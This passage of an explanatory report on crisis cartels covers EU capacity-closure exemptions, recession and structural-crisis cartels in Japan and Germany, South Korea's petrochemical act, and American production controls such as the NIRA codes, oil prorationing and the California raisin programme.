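| Closures known in advance | Yes, each producer had its own cut | Yes, the plan identified them | No, processors would volunteer |
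| Duration | Cuts due by mid-1986 | Fixed term | Closures within 12 months; limits of five years on land and two years on competing |
| Stayers' freedom to grow | Could fill their plants but not add capacity | Could fill their plants but not add capacity | No formal limit, but a levy of €11 on each extra animal |
| Payments | Penalties for missing the cuts | Common fund for closures | Stayers paid goers, using loans and a levy |
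| Output or price terms | None in the 1982 agreement | Quotas, dropped before the exemption | None |

Both the beef plan and the brick plan had a fund to pay for closures, and the beef plan restricted new capacity less than either exempted plan did. Its levy was harder to defend, because it penalised processors for using their existing plants at full capacity, which the fibre and brick producers were free to do.

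The beef processors also hadn't settled which firms would leave. An authority could assess from the fibre or brick plan whether the right plants were closing, what the closures would save and who would supply the customers. In the beef case it would have had to rely on averages. The processors could defend leaving the choice of firms open, because a firm that volunteers to leave for a given payment may be the one with least to gain from staying.

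### From permission to self-assessment

The fibre and brick producers could get an exemption only from the Commission. Under a 1962 regulation, firms notified their agreement, and the Commission could grant an exemption for a fixed period and attach conditions. While firms waited for a decision, they were normally safe from fines for what they did under the notified agreement. Notification also gave them a chance to negotiate. The brick makers learned that their quotas were unacceptable and could remove them without losing the rest of the plan.

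The system couldn't cope with the number of notifications, and the EU abolished it from 1 May 2004. Under the regulation that replaced it, quoted in Trstenjak's opinion in the beef case, an agreement that meets the four conditions is lawful, "no prior decision to that effect being required". Firms now judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. National courts and authorities can also apply the conditions, which is why the beef exemption came before an Irish court.

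Self-assessment suits crisis cartels badly, although it is quicker when the answer is clear. Closing a plant is expensive to reverse, and the firms may learn only years later that their agreement was void and that they owe fines and damages. A cautious lawyer would have trouble advising them, because the only two favourable decisions come from the old system, and Van de Walle de Ghelcke asks whether those decisions are outdated.

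He also listed ways to give firms more certainty. The Commission could publish guidelines on restructuring, or use its power under the new regulation to declare on its own initiative that an agreement is lawful. The Commission doesn't appear to have used that power for any agreement. Its most detailed guidance came in the written observations it sent to the Irish High Court in the beef case in 2010. According to the CCPC, that was only the fourth time it had intervened in a national court in this way.

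### The stricter test

The Commission repeated the substance of those observations in its submission to the OECD forum on crisis cartels in February 2011. Its starting point was that "market forces should remove unnecessary capacity from the market", a phrase that *Competition law enforcement in times of crisis* (Smits, 2013) quotes from the Irish brief. In 1984 and 1994, the Commission had accepted persistent overcapacity as evidence that firms needed an agreement, but now it wanted them to explain why the market couldn't remove it.

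The Commission accepted one main explanation, the war of attrition. It thought an agreement to cut capacity was unlikely to be indispensable unless reducing capacity was costly and the market was stable, transparent and symmetric. These features matter because each firm will hold out only if it has a realistic hope of outlasting the others. If one firm is plainly weaker, it has less reason to wait, and its rivals don't need to pay it to leave.

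The same features also weaken the firms' case on competition. In a stable market of similar firms that can see what the others are doing, the survivors can keep prices high without discussing them. The better the firms' evidence that they can't shrink alone, the more reason to doubt that they will compete hard afterwards. Their case would then need something else to keep prices down, such as imports or powerful customers.

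Even firms in a real war of attrition would have to show that less restrictive solutions, such as a merger or a specialisation agreement, would not work. In a specialisation agreement, one firm stops making a product and buys it from another. EU rules exempt many of these agreements automatically, but only if the parties' combined market share is no more than 20%, and the beef processors' combined share was 93%.

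In the 1980s the European Commission had also approved some closures as part of deals between two firms. The *Commission Decision of 4 December 1986* (1987) exempted an arrangement in which the Italian groups ENI and Montedison transferred chemical businesses, arranged supplies and patent licences, and agreed to shut, shrink or convert certain plants. Van de Walle de Ghelcke questions whether a merger is always less restrictive than a closure agreement. Mergers also last longer, because few merged companies are ever split up again, whereas a closure agreement can expire.

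The Commission also became stricter about how these agreements affect consumers. Kennelly and Coates describe its approach in the brief as more rigorous and quantitative. Firms have to show that buyers at least break even, and the more competition the firms remove, the larger the savings they need.

Suppose that each of the three surplus plants costs €4 million a year to keep open, and that without an agreement they would all close in two years anyway. Closing them now saves:

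3 plants × €4 million × 2 years = €24 million

Suppose also that closing them early raises the price by €5 a tonne during those two years. Buyers of 700,000 tonnes a year then pay an extra:

700,000 × €5 × 2 years = €7 million

The savings are more than three times the buyers' loss, but the plan qualifies only if at least €7 million of the savings reaches the buyers. That may not happen, because closing a plant saves fixed costs, such as maintenance and security, but doesn't make it cheaper to produce one more tonne elsewhere. The remaining owners therefore have little new reason to cut prices. Filling the surviving plants might also save some fuel per tonne, and buyers are more likely to share in that saving.

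The owners could make a stronger case by showing that the market would take much longer to close the plants, which would make the agreement more valuable to them. But buyers would also lose €3.5 million a year for longer, so the agreement would be no fairer to buyers.

**What the firms have to prove.** Taken together, the Commission's reports, the two exemptions and its brief require roughly the following evidence:

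1. The surplus is structural. The industry has a record of low capacity use and losses, with no lasting improvement in sight.
2. The closures will produce real savings. The firms can identify the capacity that will go, what it costs to keep, and who will serve its customers.
3. The market won't remove the surplus on its own in a reasonable time, and neither a merger nor a narrower agreement would do as well.
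4. Every restriction is needed for those savings. The plan has a fixed end and contains no price or output terms.
5. Buyers will receive enough of the savings to make up for any higher prices.
6. The remaining firms will still face serious competition, from one another or from outside.

The Commission thought firms would find it "very difficult" to pass the test for exemption. Its caution about prices is easy to defend, but its confidence in market forces is less so. Japan's cement producers kept almost all their surplus kilns for a decade, and the Commission's own account of a war of attrition explains how that can happen. If such delays are common, a test that hardly anyone passes will block some closures that could have left both owners and buyers better off. The number is unknown because firms that expect to fail the test don't usually publish their plans.

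### Closures in 2025 and 2026

The synthetic fibres and Dutch bricks agreements appear to be the only industry-wide closure plans that the Commission has formally exempted. European chemical and steel producers again had too much capacity in 2025 and 2026, but no published decision from those years seems to have cleared or refused an agreement to close it.

Companies have instead been closing plants on their own, which needs no exemption. Dow, for example, announced in 2025 that it would shut its ethylene plant at Böhlen in eastern Germany. Firms could still have made agreements without any decision being issued, since they no longer have to notify them. But a plan covering most of an industry would be hard to hide from its customers, any of whom could challenge it in court.

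## Crisis cartels authorised by statute in Japan and Germany

The European Commission had to fit the fibre and brick closures into a general exemption that doesn't mention surplus capacity. Japan in 1953 and West Germany in 1957 had already written exemptions for industries in trouble. Both countries later abolished them, but South Korea passed a law with some of the same features in December 2025.

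### Japan's recession cartels

Japan adopted its Antimonopoly Act in 1947, under American occupation. Ohata and Kurosawa's *Policy transfer and its limits* describes it as the world's most draconian competition law at the time. The occupation ended in 1952, and in 1953 Japan's parliament amended the Act to let producers form cartels in a recession with the Fair Trade Commission's approval.

The producers had to meet four conditions, which Hirose (廣瀬, 2026) sets out in *カルテル法制史における昭和50年代前半の展開（2・完）*, a history of Japanese cartel law in the late 1970s:

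1. Supply and demand for a particular product were badly out of balance.
2. The price had fallen below the average cost of production.
3. A considerable share of the producers might have to stop production.
4. The producers couldn't solve the problem by making their own businesses more efficient.

Whether an industry meets the second condition depends partly on how full its plants are, because average cost rises as output falls. Suppose a plant that can make 100,000 tonnes a year has fixed costs of $4 million a year and spends another $50 on each tonne. Its average cost is $90 a tonne at full capacity and about $107 at 70% of capacity. If the price is $100, the plant makes money when it is full but loses money at 70%. An industry that has built too many plants can therefore meet the condition even if demand hasn't fallen.

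The Act also allowed cartels regardless of what had caused the slump. Officials had first meant to exclude lasting falls in demand, but the government dropped that limit before the bill reached the Diet. The first approved cartel limited sales of hemp yarn from April 1956, and the Commission later acknowledged that the industry's problem had been structural.

An approved cartel could limit production, sales or equipment. It could fix prices only if limiting production was technically impractical or wouldn't be enough. It couldn't go further than the slump required, unduly harm consumers or related businesses, discriminate unfairly, or unreasonably stop firms from joining or leaving. The Commission approved each cartel for a set period and often published its terms and members. Companies outside the cartel could object, and the Commission then held a public hearing.

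### How Japan used the exemption

The Fair Trade Commission had never wanted recession cartels, and at first it approved none. From 1955, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry got round this by recommending an output level to each company in a troubled industry. The Commission tolerated the practice, although it had the same harmful effects as a cartel, according to Hirose (廣瀬, 2025) in *カルテル法制史における高度経済成長期の展開*.

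Companies found the ministry's advice hard to refuse. In November 1965 Sumitomo Metal Industries announced that it would produce more steel than the ministry had recommended. It accepted the need for cuts but wanted the ministry to base the company's share on recent output and to leave out exports. The same day, the ministry threatened to reduce the foreign currency that Sumitomo needed to import coking coal. The company gave in the following January.

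Steel was by then an exception. Consumer prices had been rising, so the government had promised to phase out these recommendations, and most other industries applied for recession cartels instead. There were 16 recession cartels in March 1966, the highest year-end count on record. They covered products including sugar, cameras, steel plate and bearing steel, and most limited production or sales. Japanese law then exempted 1,079 cartels in all, most of them among small businesses or in foreign trade.

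The Commission approved 13 recession cartels during the 1971 slump, including ones in steel, petrochemicals and paper. From 1975 to 1980 the yearly count ranged from one to six, and Ohata and Kurosawa date the last one to 1989.

The steel cartel of the early 1970s shows how far the Commission had loosened the conditions. It approved a cartel for products such as plate and pipe, which made up 67.6% of steel output. But the cartel limited crude steel, the raw material for all steel products, so it also restricted the other 32.4%. Officials explained that checking each product separately was almost impossible because a mill makes many products on the same equipment. In late November 1972 steel prices rose sharply and supplies ran short. The Commission considered ending the cartel but let it continue.

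### Permission to scrap plant

None of the recession cartels up to the late 1970s scrapped any equipment. When they limited equipment, they cut operating days or had owners seal or store machines that could be used again later.

Officials disagreed about whether producers needed permission to scrap plant together. In 1966 the Commission told the ministry that it did not object to joint scrapping that had no real effect on supply and demand in the near future. By December 1977 its staff had taken almost the opposite view, telling the government's legal office that capacity determines what a market can supply later, so companies making up most of an industry would normally break the law if they agreed to limit it, whether or not prices rose. The European Court of Justice reached much the same conclusion about Irish beef three decades later.

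The Commission's chairman thought the exemption could cover scrapping capacity. In November 1977 he told the Diet that it would be odd if the law could help industries in an ordinary recession but not those with deeper, structural problems. One objection was that scrapping has lasting effects, whereas a recession cartel was supposed to be a temporary emergency measure.

The ministry's own draft law, of January 1978, would have let the minister plan an industry's capacity, direct companies to scrap plant together, and forbid companies outside the scheme to build more. The Commission, which would only have been consulted, objected strongly, as did 25 legal scholars and some of the companies the law was meant to help. More than half of the electric-furnace steelmakers supported the draft, but nine argued that it would weaken healthy companies by treating them the same as weak ones. The textile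 company Nisshinbo said the law would encourage the selfishness of marginal firms.

The government dropped the power over outsiders and a separate exemption for mergers. It also required the Commission's consent before the minister could direct joint scrapping. The resulting Depressed Industries Stabilisation Law of 1978 worked in stages:

1. The ministry drew up a plan for the industry's capacity after consulting an advisory council.
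2. Companies made the cuts themselves. A public fund guaranteed loans that helped them pay for the scrapping.
3. If the cuts went too slowly, the minister could instruct the companies to act together. An internal ministry memo said that the instruction would set a total for the industry and rules for reaching it, but wouldn't assign a cut to each company.

The third stage left the companies to negotiate who would scrap what, as the cement producers later did when they agreed on side payments.

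A successor law followed in 1983. The minister responsible said it should be the last of its kind, and it lapsed in 1988. Cement producers still began another round of scrapping that December.

### Why Japan repealed the exemption

By the 1990s the recession exemption had few defenders. Ohata and Kurosawa say the Commission had always seen it as a compromise it accepted reluctantly, while the ministry had lost interest in managing declining industries. The United States was running a large trade deficit with Japan and criticised its lenient treatment of cartels. Japanese voters had also become hostile to bureaucrats' influence over business. The cabinet approved a deregulation plan in 1995, and in 1997 the Diet abolished or amended about 20 other laws that exempted cartels. The recession exemption ended in July 1999.

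Japan still allows some cartels, with 36 in place under 12 laws in March 2024, according to Hirose's 2025 article. A law passed in 2020 lets local bus companies in shrinking areas get permission to run services jointly. It is meant to preserve services that might otherwise disappear, which is almost the reverse of paying a competitor to close.

### Germany's structural-crisis cartels

West Germany's competition act of 1957 banned cartels in general but listed several exceptions. One of them let the Federal Cartel Office permit a structural-crisis cartel among manufacturers, on three conditions:

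- Sales had fallen because of a lasting change in demand.
- The agreement was necessary for a planned adjustment of capacity to demand.
- Its terms took account of the economy as a whole and the public interest.

The first condition excluded ordinary recessions, which the Japanese exemption had been meant to cover. It also seems to have excluded industries that had built too much capacity. The Irish beef processors, for example, might have had trouble showing that a fall in demand had caused their surplus. The second condition ruled out a cartel that only shared out orders until business improved.

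German companies rarely used the exemption. The best-documented case concerns welded steel mesh, which builders use to reinforce concrete. On 31 May 1983 the Cartel Office let German mesh producers form a cartel to cut capacity. They could also set delivery quotas and, for the first two years, fix prices. The office renewed the permission once, and it expired in 1988.

The European Commission wouldn't have accepted quotas or price fixing in the synthetic fibres agreement it exempted a year later, but both were useful to the mesh producers. Quotas stop a producer from losing customers to rivals that haven't scrapped their machines yet, and higher prices help pay for the closures. Higher prices also attract imports, though, and a German permission didn't bind producers elsewhere.

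The German company Baustahlgewebe dealt with this by agreeing with foreign producers to limit imports into Germany. The Cartel Office's permission didn't cover these agreements. In 1989 the European Commission fined 14 mesh producers for these and other agreements in several countries. Baustahlgewebe's fine was 4.5 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), which the European courts had reduced to 2.95 million by the end of 1998.

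Germany abolished the exemption in July 2005, when it adapted its competition act to the EU's new system of self-assessment. A Bundestag paper from that year describes the changes to German law as mandatory and overdue, because European competition law applies directly in Germany and takes precedence. If an agreement affects trade between member states, permission under German law can't exempt it from Article 101. An agreement covering most of a German industry would usually have that effect, so the exemption could have helped only a few local industries.

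### How the designs compare

| | Japan, recession cartels | Japan, law of 1978 | Germany, structural-crisis cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Price below average cost, with many producers at risk | Lasting surplus in an industry the government had designated | Fall in sales from a lasting change in demand |
| Main measure | Limits on production or sales | Joint scrapping | Planned cuts in capacity |
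| Who approved | Fair Trade Commission | Ministry, with the Commission's consent | Federal Cartel Office |
| Duration | Set for each cartel, renewable | Five years for the law itself | Normally up to three years, renewable |
| Outsiders | Free to compete | Free to compete and expand | Free to compete |
| Leaving | Cartel couldn't unreasonably prevent it | Formally voluntary | Allowed for good cause |
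| End | Repealed 1999 | Replaced 1983; successor lapsed 1988 | Abolished 2005 |

None of the three designs bound firms outside the cartel, which gave buyers some protection if the members raised prices. It also gave the organisers a reason to control these firms by other means. The Japanese ministry asked for a legal power to stop them expanding, and Baustahlgewebe made illegal agreements with them. In the steel dispute of 1965, the ministry used its control of foreign currency against a company that wouldn't cooperate.

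Germany's trigger fits the economic case for a crisis cartel better than Japan's original recession test, because an agreement to close plants makes little sense if demand will recover in two years. But to apply Germany's trigger, an authority has to predict demand. Japan's test relied on current prices and costs, which an authority can check but which don't show whether the surplus will last.

### Whether plants closed

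Ohata and Kurosawa conclude that Japan's authorised cartels tended to discourage companies from leaving the market, although they don't measure the effect. The cement industry's three output cartels, which left its kilns in place, support this conclusion. If a cartel raises the price of what a company still sells, the company can better afford to keep idle plant. It may also want to keep the plant to support its claim to a larger quota. In its 1967 economic plan, the Japanese government warned that easy agreements on production or prices would blur companies' responsibility and delay restructuring.

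Agreements to scrap capacity have a better record, but it is hard to know how much they contributed. Aluminium was one of the industries in the ministry's 1978 draft, and almost all of Japan's smelters had closed by the late 1980s. Most would probably have closed without a scheme, because smelting uses a great deal of electricity, which the oil crises had made very expensive in Japan.

Some cartels outlasted the slump that justified them, as the steel cartel did in 1972, and others led to further arrangements. Japanese producers of four synthetic fibres cut output on the ministry's advice from October 1977, as a recession cartel from April 1978, and then under a system of official demand forecasts until December 1979. They also had a cartel to scrap capacity from November 1978 to March 1981. They therefore coordinated continuously for almost three and a half years, although some of this may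 have been justified because the surplus was supposedly structural.

Most recession cartels ended, however. The count fell from 16 in 1966 to two in 1975, despite 13 approvals in between. Time limits and an approving body that disliked cartels probably helped.

### South Korea's petrochemical law

In 2025 the South Korean government wanted the country's petrochemical companies to close 2.7 to 3.7 million tons of naphtha cracking capacity, up to a quarter of the total. Naphtha crackers are plants that turn an oil product into ethylene and other ingredients for plastics. ChemOrbis (2026) reported that in October the companies were still arguing over how to divide the cuts.

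They also worried that the negotiations themselves would be illegal. Meeting the target would mean closing roughly one large cracker in each industrial complex. Financial News (2025) identified the ban on joint action in the country's Fair Trade Act as the main obstacle. The industry had asked for a temporary exemption in 2024, but the government was reluctant to make an exception for one industry, according to Asia Business Daily.

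It changed its position within about a year. On 2 December 2025 South Korea's National Assembly passed a special act for the petrochemical industry by 235 votes to 1. The act permits joint action in exceptional cases, lets companies exchange information for restructuring, and shortens merger reviews, Asia Business Daily reported. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces competition law, helped the industry ministry prepare the act. In April 2026 the cabinet approved a decree that sets out how companies apply for joint action, how the government reviews applications, and when companies must give notice before exchanging information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of Special Act on Petrochemicals Passes Cabinet*.

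The first restructuring project is a merger rather than a cartel. Lotte Chemical and HD Hyundai are combining their operations at the Daesan complex, and the government has promised more than 2.1 trillion won (about $1.46 billion) in aid, according to S&P Global. The KFTC cleared the deal with conditions on 20 August 2026, according to MLex's *Lotte Chemical, HD Hyundai petrochemical restructuring cleared with KFTC remedies* (2026). The law firm BKL says the regulator was mainly concerned that the number of Korean suppliers of two plastics would fall from four to three. The next project to reach the KFTC, at Yeosu, is also a merger, according to Argus' *S Korea starts review of Lotte Chemical, YNCC merger* (2026).

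Companies that merge share the burden of cuts because they share the profits of whatever capacity stays open. Japan's producers had to divide that burden through quotas and side payments. But a merger doesn't bind other producers. Ulsan has three producers, and Daum's *Lotte-HD Hyundai Daesan Merger Signals Full-Scale Petrochemical Restructuring in Korea* reports that one of them, S-Oil, is building new ethylene capacity while the other two favour cuts.

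## Production limits backed by American governments: NIRA codes, oil and raisins

Unlike Japan and Germany, the United States never adopted a standing exemption for industries in a slump. But during the Depression, federal and state governments backed production limits in several industries. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA) of 1933, industries drafted their own rules, called codes, and the President approved them. State officials set quotas for oil production. In California, growers and state officials ran a raisin programme that state law made compulsory. The Supreme Court struck down the NIRA codes but upheld the oil quotas and the raisin programme.

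### Codes that industries wrote for themselves

President Franklin Roosevelt believed that excessive competition had pushed down prices and wages, and that low wages had reduced demand. Under the NIRA, each industry drew up a "code of fair competition" with guidance from a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA). A code had to raise wages and recognise collective bargaining. In return, companies could cooperate under it without breaking antitrust law. By 1934 the codes covered over 500 industries with nearly 80% of private employment outside farming, according to *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004).

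*An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) reports from earlier research that officials received more than 700 code applications in the first six weeks, too many to check properly. The early codes therefore came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

Many codes limited production. The cotton textile code barred mills from running their machines for more than two 40-hour shifts a week. A mill that had been running three shifts lost a third of its output, while a mill running one shift lost nothing and could take some of the busier mill's customers. The limit spread the work among more mills without closing any.

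The lumber code's administrators estimated how much timber buyers would want and divided the total into quotas for regions and then for sawmills. The steel code barred companies from starting to build new blast furnaces or steelmaking capacity but did not limit output. Over 400 codes also required companies to file their prices and give notice of any change, so rivals could respond before a price cut won any customers.

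### Why companies stopped complying

Anyone who broke a code risked a $500 fine, six months in prison, or both, and each further day counted as a new offence. The government relied more on the Blue Eagle, an emblem that companies could display only while they complied. Roosevelt asked the public to buy from companies that displayed it.

Taylor and Klein use a simple model to explain when a company would comply. Suppose a company earns $50,000 a year if everyone follows the code, but has to pay $5,000 of that in extra wages. If it alone cheats, it earns $60,000 and avoids the extra wages. Officials may then fine it and take away its Blue Eagle, which would cost it $50,000 in all. If p is the chance of punishment that the company expects, it complies as long as:

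50,000 − 5,000 ≥ 60,000 − p × 50,000, so p ≥ 0.30.

Companies at first expected the NRA to punish cheating, but it rarely did. Its compliance division had about 1,400 staff and 54 local offices, but these offices could only explain the rules and threaten further action. Headquarters in Washington could take away a company's Blue Eagle emblem, but fines and prison required another agency to bring a case. In October 1933 a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, made national news as the first person to lose the Blue Eagle. Other companies cheated without the NRA catching them, their rivals noticed, and by the spring of 1934 the codes were breaking down.

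Taylor and Klein found that output and wages in different industries moved with public confidence in the Blue Eagle, which they measured by how prominently the emblem appeared in newspaper advertisements. This fits their explanation, although advertisers may also have dropped the emblem because the codes were already failing.

A government that does enforce quotas can keep a cartel going for much longer. Under the New Deal, American sugar manufacturers received sales quotas that lasted from 1934 to 1974. In *The Economic Performance of Cartels*, Schmitz, Qi and Bridgman (2009) found that the rules attached to these quotas significantly distorted how each factory produced sugar and where the industry was located.

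### Did the codes reduce output?

Economists disagree about how much the codes helped companies collude. Collusion is usually easier when a few firms hold most of a market. *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation* (Alexander, 1994) estimated how concentrated an industry had to be for collusion to be profitable. The threshold was 60% in 1933. It disappeared in 1935, which suggests that the codes had let even fragmented industries collude. It returned in 1937 at only 38%, so some of the cooperation may have outlasted the codes.

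Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, found no such shift when he used the same set of industries throughout. He also found that the codes had no apparent effect on price-cost margins, perhaps because many of their terms were unenforceable.

Margins may be a poor test of these codes, because the codes raised wages as well as prices. When both rise, a company's margin can stay the same while its customers pay more and buy less. For example, according to *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014), macaroni makers' margins didn't change, but their prices became more alike, changed less from one period to the next, and responded less to costs, all of which are signs of collusion.

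Taylor's *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* (2002) found that the NIRA reduced manufacturing output. But in his later book, according to *Book Reviews* (2019), he found little evidence that the cartels had kept output well below the competitive level and prices well above it. Both findings could be right if higher wages reduced output more than the agreed limits did.

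American real output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27% below it in 1939. Cole and Ohanian simulated the economy with and without the New Deal's cartel and labour policies, and attributed about 60% of the gap to those policies.

That estimate covers much more than the codes, including the stronger union rights that Congress granted in 1935 and the government's tolerance of collusion after the codes ended. The Justice Department brought an average of 6.5 new antitrust cases a year from 1935 to 1938, down from 12.5 in the 1920s. In the year to May 1936, the Interior Department received identical bids from steel companies on 257 occasions. We therefore can't use the 60% figure to measure how much harm a limit on machine hours or a lumber quota did.

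The economist Gauti Eggertsson reached the opposite conclusion, that the NIRA helped the recovery. His argument depends on the unusual conditions of 1933, when prices were falling and interest rates were near zero. If people expect prices to rise, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, so even a policy that promotes monopoly can increase spending.

Neumann and Taylor, in *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal*, followed 11 industries through six policy periods and concluded that the NIRA slowed a recovery that had already begun. Manufacturing output was 6% lower in June 1935, just after the codes ended, than in June 1933, when they were introduced. It then rose nearly 41% by April 1937. Monetary and budget policy also helped, so the end of the codes doesn't explain the whole rebound. The rebound also fits poorly with Cole and Ohanian's argument that the government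 went on favouring cartels after 1935.

### Why the Supreme Court ended the codes

In May 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the codes in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, a case that had little to do with limits on production. A family of poultry wholesalers in Brooklyn had broken the code for live poultry in New York, mainly by letting shopkeepers choose individual chickens instead of taking them as they came from the coop. The Court unanimously overturned their convictions, for two reasons.

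The main reason was that Congress had given away its power to make laws. The government argued that members of an industry understood its problems best. Chief Justice Hughes replied that this didn't entitle trade associations to write laws for everyone in the industry, including companies that objected. The President's approval didn't solve the problem, because the Act gave him almost no standard for deciding which codes to approve. Its aims included making the fullest possible use of existing capacity and avoiding undue limits on production "except as may be temporarily required", so he could have used them to justify either expanding an industry's output or cutting it.

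Hughes had let the producers in *Appalachian Coals* cooperate, but they had joined their plan voluntarily, whereas a company that ignored a NIRA code could face criminal charges. He also refused to read the Constitution more broadly because of the Depression, writing, "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power."

The other reason was that Congress could regulate commerce between states, but the wholesalers sold their chickens locally. The U.S. Supreme Court thought their wages and working hours affected interstate trade only indirectly. Later rulings gave Congress much wider power over the economy, so this objection would matter far less today. Cole and Ohanian write that the Court struck down the Act primarily because it suspended antitrust law, but the Court didn't base its decision on that.

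Congress could therefore still authorise a cartel if it set the terms itself, as it did for coal prices in 1937.

### Oil and the rule of capture

Oil producers had a reason to limit production that cotton mills and sawmills didn't have. Under the rule of capture, landowners owned whatever oil came up through wells on their land, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's. Any oil they left in the ground might therefore end up in the neighbour's well.

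Natural gas in an oil pool pushes the oil to the surface, and fast production wastes that pressure. Suppose two owners drill into the same pool. Each recovers 500,000 barrels if both produce slowly, but only 300,000 if both produce as fast as they can. An owner who slows down alone loses oil to the other, so both produce fast. A limit on both owners gives them more oil, and buyers eventually get more too.

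Oklahoma passed a law against wasteful oil production in 1915. When a pool could not produce at its full rate without waste, each producer was entitled to a proportionate share of what the pool could yield without waste. State officials divided production this way, a practice called prorationing, almost continuously from 1927. The law defined waste broadly, to include production beyond "transportation or marketing facilities or reasonable market demands" as well as lost oil and gas.

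The Champlin Refining Company challenged the system. It had nine wells in the Oklahoma City field, a pipeline to its own refinery, and steel tanks. It wasted none of the oil it produced, but the state still limited it to about 6% of what those wells could produce.

In *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the quotas. Even if Champlin had used every barrel it produced, full production would have wasted gas pressure and forced its neighbours to produce faster in self-defence. Many of those neighbours had no pipelines or proper storage. In June 1931 the field's 746 wells could produce almost 3 million barrels a day, but the pipelines could carry only 316,000. Oil without a buyer would have gone into open earthen pits, where oil leaked, evaporated or caught fire.

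The state had no budget for running the quotas, so producers paid the salaries of the two umpires who supervised the measuring of wells, and committees of producers helped without pay. The Court accepted this because the umpires and committees only collected information and checked compliance, while the state commission held hearings and issued the orders.

The justices did rule against the state on one provision, which allowed a court to seize the wells of anyone who committed "waste". They found that term too vague for a penalty. A producer can obey a quota set in barrels, but it can't tell on its own when the whole field's output has exceeded reasonable demand.

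### Conservation or higher prices?

The Court also accepted a finding that Oklahoma's limits on production were not meant to fix prices and had not done so. Crude had fallen from over $2 a barrel when the first order took effect to 35 cents by the trial. The commission had also allowed each pool to produce enough to meet all the demand for its oil.

Neither fact rules out that the quotas affected prices, which might have fallen further or sooner without them. "Market demand" also depends on price, since buyers want more oil at 35 cents a barrel than at $2. If officials allow only as much production as refiners will buy at the current price, they remove the surplus that would have made oil cheaper.

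A limit meant only to conserve oil would depend on each pool's pressure and geology, not on the price of oil. Oklahoma's limits also changed with demand. That was reasonable where pipelines were full and the extra oil would have spilled into pits, but it is harder to defend once a producer has somewhere to put its oil. A narrower solution to the rule of capture was for the owners to let one operator run the whole pool and share the proceeds, which would end the race to pump without tying production to statewide demand.

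Time reported that industry leaders welcomed the ruling and expected other states to follow Oklahoma. Texas had similar rules, and by 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court considered their constitutionality settled. But the Court observed in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co.* that attempts to divide production fairly almost always lead to lawsuits.

Quotas in one state also did little good if producers in the next state ignored theirs. The NIRA had let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced in excess of state quotas. In January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down that power in *Panama Refining*, because Congress hadn't said when he should use it. Congress imposed the ban itself a few weeks later, in the Connally Act, at about the time the major companies began their gasoline-buying scheme. The Act let the President suspend the ban if supplies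 ran short.

Also in 1935, Oklahoma, Texas and several other states formed the Interstate Oil Compact, with Congress's consent. They agreed to prevent waste but couldn't impose quotas on one another, and the compact expressly disclaimed any aim of fixing prices. Each state set its own production limits, often using federal forecasts of demand, and the federal government stopped producers from shipping oil produced above those limits. This arrangement could control supply much as a cartel would, without the oil companies needing to agree with one another.

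### California's raisins

Raisin growers had ordinary overcapacity, and they couldn't claim that limiting sales would produce more raisins. The price had reached $235 a ton in 1921, and growers planted so many more vines that from 1922 the price was usually between $40 and $60. In some years, that was below the cost of production. Between 30% and 50% of each crop was still unsold when the next one came in.

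Under a California law of 1933, ten growers could petition for a marketing programme. A state commission held hearings, and a committee made up mostly of the growers' nominees drafted the programme, which the commission could change before approving it. The programme took effect if 65% of the growers, with at least 51% of the acreage, consented. After that it bound everyone, and selling outside it was a crime.

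The programme for 1940 divided the crop as follows:

| Share of crop | What happened to it | Payment to the grower |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% | The committee kept it off the ordinary market and sold it for by-products and similar uses | Advance of $25 to $27.50 a ton |
| 50% | The committee sold it gradually, and not below the market price | Advance of $50 to $55 a ton |
| 30% | The grower sold it freely | Market price, less a fee of $2.50 a ton |

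Growers thus lost control of about 70% of the crop, although the committee could still sell most of it later. The price rose from $45 a ton to at least $55 as soon as the programme took effect. At the lower advances, a grower with 100 tons would receive:

20 × $25 + 50 × $50 + 30 × ($55 − $2.50) = $4,575

The same crop would have brought $4,500 at the old price. The grower was therefore slightly better off immediately and might receive more when the committee sold the pooled raisins. Buyers paid at least 22% more for the raisins that growers sold freely. The programme didn't remove any vines, so it did nothing about the overplanting that had caused the surplus.

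A grower and packer named Brown had already promised to deliver more raisins than the programme would let him sell, and he sued. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if growers had organised it privately. But it found nothing in the Act's text or history to suggest that Congress had meant to restrain state governments. California had imposed the limits by law, so the growers' support for them didn't make the programme a private conspiracy.

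This reasoning protects the states' power to govern themselves, but it also lets a state make outsiders pay for a cartel. California grew almost all the raisins that Americans ate, and at least 90% of its crop left the state, so most of the people who paid the higher price couldn't vote against it. The Court was less troubled by this because federal policy also supported higher farm prices. Federal officials had helped to draft the programme, and a federal agency had lent it over $5 million.

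Growers later had a similar federal programme. The Supreme Court limited it in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that the government must pay growers for the raisins it takes. A limit on production might affect a grower's income in the same way, but it wouldn't count as the same kind of taking.

### When a state can protect a cartel

*Parker* is the source of state action immunity, which shields restraints from federal antitrust law when a state adopts and supervises them. In the same decision, the Court said that a state can't protect companies simply by authorising them to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful.

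In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court turned this limit into a test with two requirements:

1. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition.
2. The state must actively supervise what private companies do under that policy.

*Midcal* concerned a California law under which wine producers set the prices that wholesalers had to charge. The state's policy was clear, but officials neither set the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable, so the law failed the second requirement.

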